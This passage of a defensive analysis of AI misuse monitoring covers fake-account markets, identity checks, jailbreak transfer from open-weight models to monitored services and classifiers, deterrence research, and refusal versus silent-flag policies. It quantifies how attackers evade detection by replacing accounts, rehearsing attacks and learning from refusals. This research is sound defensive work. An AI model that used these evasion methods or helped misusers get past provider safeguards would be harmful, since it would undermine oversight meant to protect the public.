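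The theorem therefore applies when traces do not accumulate against anyone. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in May 2026 did much better, but it faced an easier problem. Its rules treated every hacking exercise as forbidden, so it didn't have to distinguish attackers from innocent people who wanted the same help. The attackers also made enough related requests for the monitor to group them. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught after one refusal, whereas Sun and colleagues let the attacker try again from another account.

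Sun and colleagues adapted this monitor for their benchmark, where it blocked nothing at its chosen setting. That result is weak evidence against the original monitor because the adapted version read only the first 400 characters of each request, and in nearly all the matching innocent requests tested, those characters contained only background text.

The two results are compatible. A real provider's protection depends on how many innocent people make the same requests, how much material attackers reuse, and how hard it is to get a new identity. The provider has the most control over the last.

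### The Sybil problem

In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without a central operator. He argued that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a computer in a large network can't reliably tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different parties.

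One possible defence is to make each newcomer prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a puzzle that takes a computer a while. But someone with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pose as a hundred participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass any number of them with the same computer. Letting members vouch for newcomers also fails once an attacker controls enough members, since these can vouch for any number of further fakes.

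An AI provider is a central authority, so it can in principle do better, but it has to check something that one person can't easily have twice. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no way to ensure one identity per person, and that doing so in practice takes a manual or in-person process, which may be expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

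### What a fake account costs

Many online services text a code to a new user's phone. This check has the same weakness as Douceur's puzzles, because one SIM card can pass it on hundreds of platforms, and such verifications are sold on an open market. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives their average prices for the year to July 2025, from an index that tracks more than 500 platforms.

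| Country | One verification | Two verifications | Number that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.16 | 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.20 | 10,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.52 | about 3,850 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $6.48 | about 310 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $9.86 | about 200 |

These prices can serve as c, the cost of replacing an account, in the lost-accounts formula. In the ten-step example, the attacker loses two accounts on average, so detection would add 52 cents to the cost of the campaign at the US price.

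Some purchases fail, which raises the price of each usable account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. At the 21% rate, each usable account costs about $1.24, so the two lost accounts cost about $2.48. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

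An account on an AI service may cost more than these averages, especially if it needs a paid subscription. But the same trade also affects AI companies. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) describes a growing market for fraudulent accounts, in which people use bulk email addresses to create fake accounts on many other services. Nearly all of these services, including AI platforms, require an email address.

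The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules, so regulation can raise prices. However, an attacker may be able to choose the country, and would then need to pay only the lowest price among the countries whose phone numbers the provider accepts.

A payment check can raise the price of an account further and may reveal that several accounts use the same card. If each account then cost $20, the two lost accounts would add $40 to the attacker's expenses. That might make a petty scam unprofitable, but it would hardly stop someone planning a mass killing.

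### Identity checks and vetted access

Government documents are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI published a verification process for organisations seeking API access to its most advanced models. According to Singh (2025), one government ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker with a single passport might therefore need about six months to replace two verified accounts, but would wait less if they could borrow or buy other people's documents.

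Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must show a physical photo ID, not a scan or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI sometimes asks ordinary users for a government ID too, and can't make exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

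Anthropic's page doesn't say whether the company compares new documents with those of people it has banned. Without such a comparison, a ban may achieve little. For example, the attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Providers mostly reserve their strictest checks for people who want sensitive help. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its cybersecurity programme, which it now calls Daybreak.

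Individual members need a paid plan, an identity check and, since October 2026, a physical security key, a small device for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check links a real person to the account and the key then protects it. Without the key, an attacker might steal or buy an account that someone else had verified. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that the requirement makes compromised accounts more expensive to create and resell.

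Anthropic's verification programme for security work has three levels of access, described in *Real time cyber safeguards*. Applicants have to describe their security work and confirm that they have suitable security controls. As of April 2026, *Cyber Use Case*, an application form for the programme, excluded customers with zero data retention, so members also had to accept that Anthropic would keep records.

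Vetted access can move a provider towards the good case in Sun and colleagues' theorem. The provider can recognise verified professionals when they return and be stricter with unknown accounts that ask for the same help. A banned member also can't return as easily as someone who needs only a new phone number.

But these vetting programmes cover requests that already look sensitive, such as help with testing whether an exploit works. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need its programme to review code or patch known problems, and a split task may consist entirely of requests that look just as ordinary. To use vetting against task splitting, a provider would have to require identification for at least one ordinary-looking piece of each dangerous task. The theorem suggests choosing the piece that the fewest innocent people need, but the provider would first have to know how an attacker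 might divide the task.

Verified people can also misuse a model, or let someone else do so. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects its vetting to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

### Exclusion and privacy

Identity checks also keep out honest people. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI rejects applicants under 18. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has removed approved members because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would get back in.

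Rules that slow down attackers can also slow down customers. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a business owner reported being unable to verify a long-standing company account after using the same ID for a personal one. The owner was told to try another ID or wait 90 days. An attacker with a stolen passport could supply another ID more easily than an honest customer who has only one.

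The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Anthropic's contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona also collects facial geometry templates, which count as biometric data. If these leaked, users couldn't change their faces as they would a password. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* cites a US Government Accountability Office warning about sensitive identity data being concentrated with vendors.

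Verifying every user's identity would harm many legitimate users. If a billion people had to do this and 1% failed for harmless reasons, such as an expired passport, ten million would lose access. Many others might stop asking about their health or their politics once the provider had their name on file. Determined attackers could still look for someone willing to lend them an identity.

The case for checks is much stronger for people who want help exploiting software or modifying viruses, because far fewer people need this help and a single misuser could do far more damage with it. Independent researchers would still be at a disadvantage. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, individual applicants can currently get only one of the programme's three levels of access.

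## Practising on models that no provider monitors

Bans and identity checks only affect attempts that reach the provider. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Failed attempts there use up time and computing power, but no provider has a record of them. The attacker can then send the monitored service only requests they have already rehearsed.

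How much this helps depends on transfer, which is how often an attack developed on one model works on another.

### What rehearsal does to the odds

In the earlier ten-step campaign, each attempt has a 5% chance of success (a) and a 1% risk of final detection (d), and the attacker finishes 16% of the time. Suppose the attacker now starts each step with one rehearsed request, which works at the first monitored try with probability t. If it fails undetected, the attacker goes back to ordinary attempts. The chance of passing a step is then

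t + (1 − t − d) × a / (a + d).

With t = 70%, the attacker passes each step 94% of the time and finishes the campaign 55% of the time. With t = 15%, these figures are 85% and 20%, so rehearsal barely helps.

This assumes that a rehearsed request is no more likely to lead to detection than an ordinary one. The risk could easily be higher, since a jailbreak often looks stranger than a plain question. If the risk were 10% for rehearsed requests, an attacker with t = 15% would finish only 8% of the time and would have done better without rehearsing. Rehearsal helps only if it raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the risk of detection.

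| | No rehearsal | t = 15% | t = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monitored attempts needed if no detection is final | 200 | 180 | 70 |
| Expected accounts lost if no detection is final | 2 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Finishes if the first detection is final | 16% | 20% | 55% |
| Same, with a 10% risk for each rehearsed request | 16% | 8% | 24% |

A universal jailbreak would change the calculation, because one jailbreak could work on every step. If the attacker rehearses a single jailbreak that works on either all ten steps or none, and each attempt again carries a 1% risk, the chance of finishing is 75% with t = 70% and 29% with t = 15%.

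### How often attacks transfer

The best-known early evidence comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They developed attacks on small open models, then tried these attacks on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. At least one of their attacks worked for 86.6% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2.

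Those figures allow several tries per request, so they overstate t. On GPT-4, individual attacks worked between 24% and 35% of the time. Zou and colleagues also suggest that the rates on OpenAI's models may be high because one of their practice models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

The 2023 attack does much worse on newer models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the 2023 attack transferred from a small open model to OpenAI's o4-mini 2.0% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.7%. But the newest attack in the same comparison reached 64.0% and 71.3%. Providers seem to have dealt with the old attack without preventing transfer in general.

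*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on five commercial models. An AI judge scored the answers.

| Model | Answer at least nearly complete | Answer detailed enough for a novice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
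| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

The values of t in the example, 70% and 15%, come from the middle column. A novice who needs complete instructions would have a much lower t, even on GPT-5. The figures are also rough because there were only 40 attacks. The 17.5% for Opus 4.7 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 33%.

Attacks may transfer better between related models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models and found no pair of very similar models with weak transfer. Similarity might help explain why attacks developed on OpenAI's open model worked on GPT-5, but they worked just as often on Gemini 3 Flash. *ContextualJailbreak* attributes the differences between target models mainly to how each company trains its models to refuse. Size mattered less, as the larger Claude model resisted the attacks no better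 than the smaller one.

*JailBound* (November 2026) also found low transfer to Anthropic's models, but it put OpenAI's models in the lowest range too. Transfer was higher to Gemini and highest to several open models. The conflicting results for OpenAI suggest that t depends on the attack and the practice model as well as on the target.

### Transfer past separate classifiers

Many transfer tests provide little evidence about the classifiers that providers run alongside their models. *ContextualJailbreak* developed its attacks using 50 requests, only 24 of which concerned chemical and biological threats or hacking, the areas with the strictest classifiers. The others covered topics such as misinformation and harassment.

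In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a test service that had separate classifiers for requests and answers. They succeeded 33% of the time with no prior access to the service and 71% of the time when they could query it. At t = 33%, the attacker in the ten-step example would finish 28% of the time. The higher rate required queries to the target, which a real provider could record and act on.

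The test service was strict, since McKenzie and colleagues set its classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests. However, its classifiers were small open models, and a large provider can probably build better ones.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten known attacks against filters that check the request, the answer or both. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, so they argue that tests on unprotected models probably overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. One attack succeeded 98% of the time on an unprotected open model, but with filters, between 0% and 57% of its attempts went undetected, depending on the filter.

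A provider doesn't know in advance which filter will catch a new attack. Running several would catch more attacks but also block more innocent users. A filter that recognises a rehearsed request both lowers t and produces a flag.

### What an attacker can't rehearse

An attacker can practise getting past an open model's refusals, but has no copy of the provider's classifiers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic trained its early 2025 classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same closed model that the classifiers protected. The later version is even harder to imitate because it also reads the model's activations, so the attacker would need the model itself.

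The provider can also change its safeguards after the attacker has finished practising. In the example with t = 70%, suppose an update after the fifth step makes the rehearsed requests useless. The attacker then has to complete the last five steps with ordinary attempts, and the chance of finishing falls from 55% to 30%. Such an update is more likely to occur during a long campaign than a short one.

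Reusing a rehearsed attack can also make it recognisable. Red-teamers who tested the cross-account monitor found that this happened even when they switched user IDs. An attack that is new to the provider has an advantage on its first use, but that advantage may shrink if the attacker needs the same attack for every step.

### Rehearsal by the defender

A provider can also use open models to find attacks, then try them on its own service and train its classifiers on the ones that work. Unlike an attacker, it doesn't risk a ban, and it can look up exactly which safeguard failed. If this work stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise transfer, t would fall from 70% to 35% and the attacker's chance of finishing from 55% to 29%.

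Outside researchers can help by warning providers before they publish attacks. Zou and colleagues first shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. *ContextualJailbreak* does not publish its full set of attacks, which went only to the affected providers. This lets those companies block the attacks without making them public, although an attacker might discover similar ones independently.

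Transfer can also help a provider screen requests. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether small models can check prompts before the main model receives them. If a jailbreak that works on a large model usually works on a small one, the provider can detect it from the small model's response.

One small model would probably miss many attacks. In *ContextualJailbreak*, attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b worked 72% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss model and 70% of the time on a small model from another company. Across all the pairs of open models tested, the rate ranged from 2% to 92%. A provider could use several different small models, but this would require more computing and probably produce more false positives.

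### Replacing the monitored model

An attacker who rehearses on an open-weight model must still send a request to the monitored service in the end, unless the open-weight model can do the whole task. In that case, the provider has no flags to add up and no account to ban, however good its monitoring is.

An open model that can do only part of the task still helps an attacker. If it handles seven of the ten steps, the attacker faces detection on the other three and finishes 58% of the time, slightly more often than with rehearsal at t = 70%. However, the remaining steps would probably be the hardest, and the provider may protect them better.

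Replacing a monitored model with an unmonitored one doesn't remove every trace. Someone may still have to buy laboratory supplies or break into a network that keeps its own logs. The most capable open models also need powerful hardware. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on cloud servers with data-centre chips, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A lone attacker might have to rent similar servers, which would leave a payment record but not necessarily any record of the prompts.

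Cost is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run of a simulated network attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates use prices on the developers' own services, so an attacker who wanted privacy might pay more.

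### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models are generally a few months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through a provider. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open model.

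Other general estimates are similar. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen.

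AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking. In 2025, the gap had mostly been six to ten months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

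The gap could widen again. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it doesn't claim that open models will match them on the same schedule. That July, the two institutes published a joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

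AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The gap also limits how long a provider's records can protect against a particular kind of misuse. An attacker who needs today's best closed model has to risk detection or wait until an open model catches up, and someone planning a long campaign may be willing to wait half a year. For tasks that open models can already do, monitoring mainly catches people who don't know about open models or find them too inconvenient.

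These estimates don't show how soon open models could replace closed ones for biological misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't ban users or add monitoring to every copy. CAISI warns that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits.

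Before release, the developer can still limit what the model can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking skills before publishing the weights. Kimi's 93-day lag in general ability may therefore understate how far behind it is in hacking, at least until someone trains those skills back in.

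## Field studies of deterrence

Monitoring can prevent misuse without catching anyone if people who expect to get caught decide not to try. Criminologists call this deterrence. The survival formula doesn't account for deterrence because it describes someone who has already decided to start.

### When an offence is worth it

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Let Y be the gain from the offence compared with that alternative, p the chance of punishment and f the cost of the punishment in money. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, will offend if

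Y > p × f.

Suppose a person would gain $400 from an offence and faces a 1% chance of a punishment that would cost them $30,000. The expected punishment is $300, so the offence is worthwhile. Doubling either the chance of punishment or its cost raises the expected punishment to $600, which deters them. The two changes have the same effect because only the product of certainty and severity matters.

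Becker knew that people with experience as judges thought certainty of punishment mattered more than severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk and would rather face a small chance of a heavy penalty than a large chance of a light one. For people who dislike risk, severity matters more. If offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few people and punish them extremely harshly, since police and courts cost money. But he noted that juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

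Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that offenders can respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity without being risk-seeking, because they may fail or lose what they gained. Suppose an offence brings in $1,000, the chance of getting caught is 40%, and anyone caught loses the $1,000 and pays a $500 penalty. The expected profit is $400. Doubling the penalty reduces the expected profit to $200, while doubling the chance of getting caught results in an expected loss of $200.

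An attacker may lose most of a campaign's value if the provider stops it halfway through. But if a ban costs only the $20 needed for a new account, even the certainty of being banned won't deter someone from a fraud that brings in $100.

### Certainty against severity

Field studies mostly support the judges' view. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US National Institute of Justice summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, lists first that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment. A 2024 review by NSI, a US research company, also puts certainty first, followed by the speed and then the severity of punishment.

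In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three found no deterrent effect from harsher punishment. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida hardly changed their behaviour when they turned 18 and became subject to adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult courts rated the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

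California's "three strikes" law lowered arrest rates by about 20% among people with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, compared with similar people with one. The strongest result came from a randomised trial with people who owed court fines. Many paid when they faced an imminent and almost certain stay in jail, even a short one. Nagin concludes that lengthening already long sentences deters few people, if any, but that a punishment must still be unpleasant enough to deter.

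The evidence on policing is more consistent. Some of the best comes from sudden changes in police numbers that were not caused by changes in crime. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. When terrorism alerts brought more police to the centre of Washington, D.C., crime fell. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine such evaluations found significant reductions, and none found that much crime had moved to neighbouring streets.

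Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from attempting a crime. He found only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. AI misuse probably resembles fraud more than street robbery, since the user doesn't see anyone watching. A provider that investigates accounts weeks later may catch attackers without discouraging many people from trying. Moving to another AI service is also easier than moving to another street, so the encouraging results on displacement may not apply.

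### Getting caught and getting punished

An offender goes to prison only after an arrest, a prosecution, a conviction and a sentence, and each step has its own probability. Nagin points out that the evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment comes almost entirely from the first step, arrest. This evidence doesn't show that making prison more likely after an arrest would deter anyone.

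Getting caught may deter people partly because an arrest can lose them their job or the respect of their family, whatever the court decides later. A ban from an AI service has no such effect on someone who signed up under a false name. The finding that getting caught deters people may therefore apply to bans only if users also expect the provider to identify them.

Suppose a provider detects 60% of misuse campaigns and reports 5% of those to the police, who arrest the attacker in half of the reported cases. The chance of arrest is 1.5%. Detecting 90% of campaigns would raise it to only 2.25%, while reporting half of the detected campaigns, with detection still at 60%, would raise it to 15%. An attacker who can easily replace accounts is mainly at risk from arrest, and better monitoring alone would hardly change that risk.

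### HOPE and its replication

Judge Steven Alm started HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) in 2004 to make both detection and punishment nearly certain for people who violate probation. People on probation stay out of prison as long as they meet conditions such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments. Under ordinary probation, officials often tolerate several violations and then send the person to prison for a long time. Under HOPE, a judge first warns participants what will happen, officers test them for drugs at random, and each violation leads to a few days in jail.

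*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 330 people to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Over the following year, people in HOPE failed an average of 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for those on ordinary probation, and were less than half as likely to be arrested. By 2015, programmes like HOPE had started in 28 US states.

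Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues repeated the Hawaii trial with 1,504 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and found no overall reduction in reoffending (*Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2018). A longer follow-up in Hawaii had also found a much smaller difference in new charges than the original trial, though HOPE participants were still less likely to have their probation revoked.

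| Trial | Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, first year | New arrest | 21% | 47% |
| Hawaii, longer follow-up | New charge | 42% | 47% |
| Four counties | New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Hawaii, first year | Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Hawaii, longer follow-up | Probation revoked | 13% | 27% |
| Four counties | Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |

Poor implementation probably doesn't explain the result, since the four counties mostly ran HOPE as intended. Their biggest difficulty was holding hearings within three days of a violation, but about three quarters took place within a week. Lattimore and colleagues suggest that ordinary probation may already have worked fairly well in some of the counties. In one, officers could already impose short jail stays without a judge. The researchers don't rule out that HOPE could help elsewhere, but they see little reason to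 expect large benefits from using it widely.

HOPE did seem to change the behaviour that officers checked. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports that 30% of HOPE participants missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% of the comparison group. CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates such programmes, calls HOPE ineffective but notes that participants were less likely to fail a drug test taken by only 149 people at the 12-month follow-up.

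Monitoring an AI service could have a similarly narrow effect. People might stop sending it prohibited requests but continue with an open-weight model.

HOPE also shows why a count of violations can mislead. Its participants took more than five times as many drug tests as the other group and had more than twice as many drug-related violations, even though they probably used drugs less. An AI provider that improved its monitoring could likewise issue more bans even as attempts at misuse fell.

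### What people believe about the risk

Monitoring deters people only if they believe it might catch them. According to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022), people's beliefs about which crimes carry the most certain, severe or rapid punishment don't match the actual order. However, Apel's review, *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people know the legal punishments imperfectly but do respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour relevant to them. In *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence*, Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021) point out that policing researchers usually assume, without testing it, that beliefs about risk explain the effects of policing.

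Offenders' beliefs about the risk of being caught change with experience. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, by Loughran, Brame and colleagues, draws on a project that followed more than 1,300 serious juvenile offenders for seven years after conviction. Schubert and Mulvey's *On Deterrence* reports that an arrest raised these offenders' estimates of the risk by about 5% on average. Their estimates fell when they got away with an offence. In *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating*, Thomas, Loughran and Piquero study why some people adjust their beliefs more than others.

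In a simple model, an AI user expects one misuse attempt in ten to lead to a ban and is as confident in that estimate as if they had watched ten attempts. After 20 attempts of their own without a ban, their estimate would fall to one in 30, or 3.3%. A ban on the next attempt would raise it to two in 31, or 6.5%, still below the original 10%. If the provider had silently flagged all 20 attempts, the real risk could have risen while the user's estimate fell.

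### Small risks over many attempts

A 0.1% risk per attempt sounds negligible, but over 1,000 independent attempts the chance of detection is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently carries a 0.1% risk of detection, the risk of being detected at least once over 100 attempts is 9.5%. None of these field studies tested whether offenders add up risks in this way. Hawken and Kleiman argue that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who respond less to unlikely and distant punishments than to immediate and probable ones. Such people may consider only the risk of the next attempt, which is always 0.1%.

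Even a careful planner has a reason to continue a campaign after starting it. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 attempts and pays $4,000 at the end, while detection ends it and costs $3,000. At the outset, the expected gain is about $1,470 and the expected cost about $1,900, so a risk-neutral person wouldn't start. But if they started anyway and the first 155 attempts went undetected, finishing would be worth the remaining risk. Deterrence is therefore likely to work best before a campaign begins.

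Most users can't do this calculation, because providers don't publish the risk of detection. Suppose someone thinks the risk per attempt is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of detection would be 9.5% in one case and almost 100% in the other, for an average of 55%. If they knew the risk was about 0.5%, midway between the two, the chance would be over 99%. Uncertainty should therefore make a long campaign more attractive to someone who averages the possibilities. But many people avoid gambles with unknown odds, and they might assume the worst.

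### Police action against attacks for hire

The closest digital evidence comes from booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need little skill. Many wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied an international police operation against booters, sites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2022, the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that gave legal warnings to people who registered. In May 2023, police seized another 13 addresses.

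Vu and colleagues compared four sets of attack records with the numbers expected from earlier trends and the time of year. After the December seizures, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so some of the drop may have been seasonal. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect.

Just over half of the booters seized in December came back, typically within a day, and all 11 seized in May came back. However, the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Some operators left the business, and users of a popular hacking forum seemed more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, though relatively few posts discussed it.

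These results don't isolate deterrence, because the seizures also removed the sites that people were using. An earlier British campaign left the booters running and only tried to dissuade people from using them. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, while those on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

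This is encouraging evidence that a cheap message can deter people, though countries were not randomly assigned. The message may have worked because many customers had misunderstood the law. They also seem to have been inexperienced, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a user's location, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing.

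### Which attackers monitoring can deter

People who try a jailbreak out of curiosity probably resemble these customers. They gain little from success, so even a small risk of losing a personal account with years of conversations could put them off. An opportunist who wants to commit fraud may also give up if the provider knows their real name and seems likely to report them. But someone researching viruses or network security for good reasons might also stop asking.

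Threats of punishment will have less effect on someone who wants to carry out a mass killing for ideological reasons, because they may value success above their own freedom or expect to die in the attack. A state's hacking team may be beyond the reach of foreign police, and its government pays for replacement accounts. Either might still choose another method if they expected monitoring to make their campaign fail.

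Deterrence may reduce the number of attackers by more than it reduces the harm. Suppose 900 opportunists each have a 5% chance of finishing a campaign and 100 committed attackers each have a 40% chance. On average, 85 campaigns succeed. If monitoring deters two thirds of the opportunists, the number of attackers falls by 60%, but the number of successful campaigns falls by only about 35%, to 55. Having fewer cases to review would still give the provider's staff more time for the committed attackers.

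None of these studies measures deterrence among AI users, so applying their findings to AI misuse remains informed guesswork. A provider could test these applications by announcing a stricter reporting policy in some countries before others and comparing attempts at misuse, much as researchers compared attacks on the UK with those elsewhere. A fall in flags alone wouldn't show that deterrence had worked, because users might have disguised their requests better or switched to an unmonitored model.

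## Refusals, warnings and silent flags

Monitoring deters people only if they know about it, but what they learn about it may also help them avoid detection. So each time a request looks suspicious, the provider must decide how much to reveal. The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | What the user learns | Evidence the provider gains | Help that may get through | Effect on an innocent user |
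|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | The service recognised the request | The request and the user's reaction to the refusal | None yet, but a reworded request may work | Loses the answer, but can rephrase or complain |
| Refuse and warn | Further attempts could cost the account | Any retry is stronger evidence of intent | Same as for an open refusal | May start avoiding legitimate topics |
| Give a weaker answer without saying so | Nothing, unless the drop in quality is obvious | Later requests from an unsuspecting user | Whatever the weaker answer contains | May rely on a poor answer |
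| Answer normally and record a flag | Nothing | Later requests from an unsuspecting user | The full answer | Gets the answer, but may face an unexpected ban later |

An open refusal stops the help immediately and may discourage the user, but an attacker also learns from it which wording fails. Sun and colleagues' tests with retries showed how useful such feedback can be. A silent flag withholds this feedback and preserves evidence, but the system still answers a request that may be harmful.

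A user's reaction to a refusal reveals less if the provider encourages people to try again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users that editing a blocked message before retrying often helps. An innocent person who follows this advice may look like an attacker testing different wordings. Continuing after a clear warning would be more suspicious.

### How much a refusal teaches

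Suppose an attacker needs ten useful answers for a misuse campaign, and the monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each request. At the third flag, the provider withholds the answer and permanently ends the campaign. The provider can handle the first two flagged requests in any of the ways below. After an open refusal, the attacker rewords the request and tries again. All the numbers are assumptions for illustration.

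| Handling of the first two flagged requests | Attacker gets all ten useful answers | Average number of useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal that teaches the attacker nothing | 1.9% | 3.0 |
| Open refusal, after which the monitor flags only 10% of requests | 74% | 8.9 |
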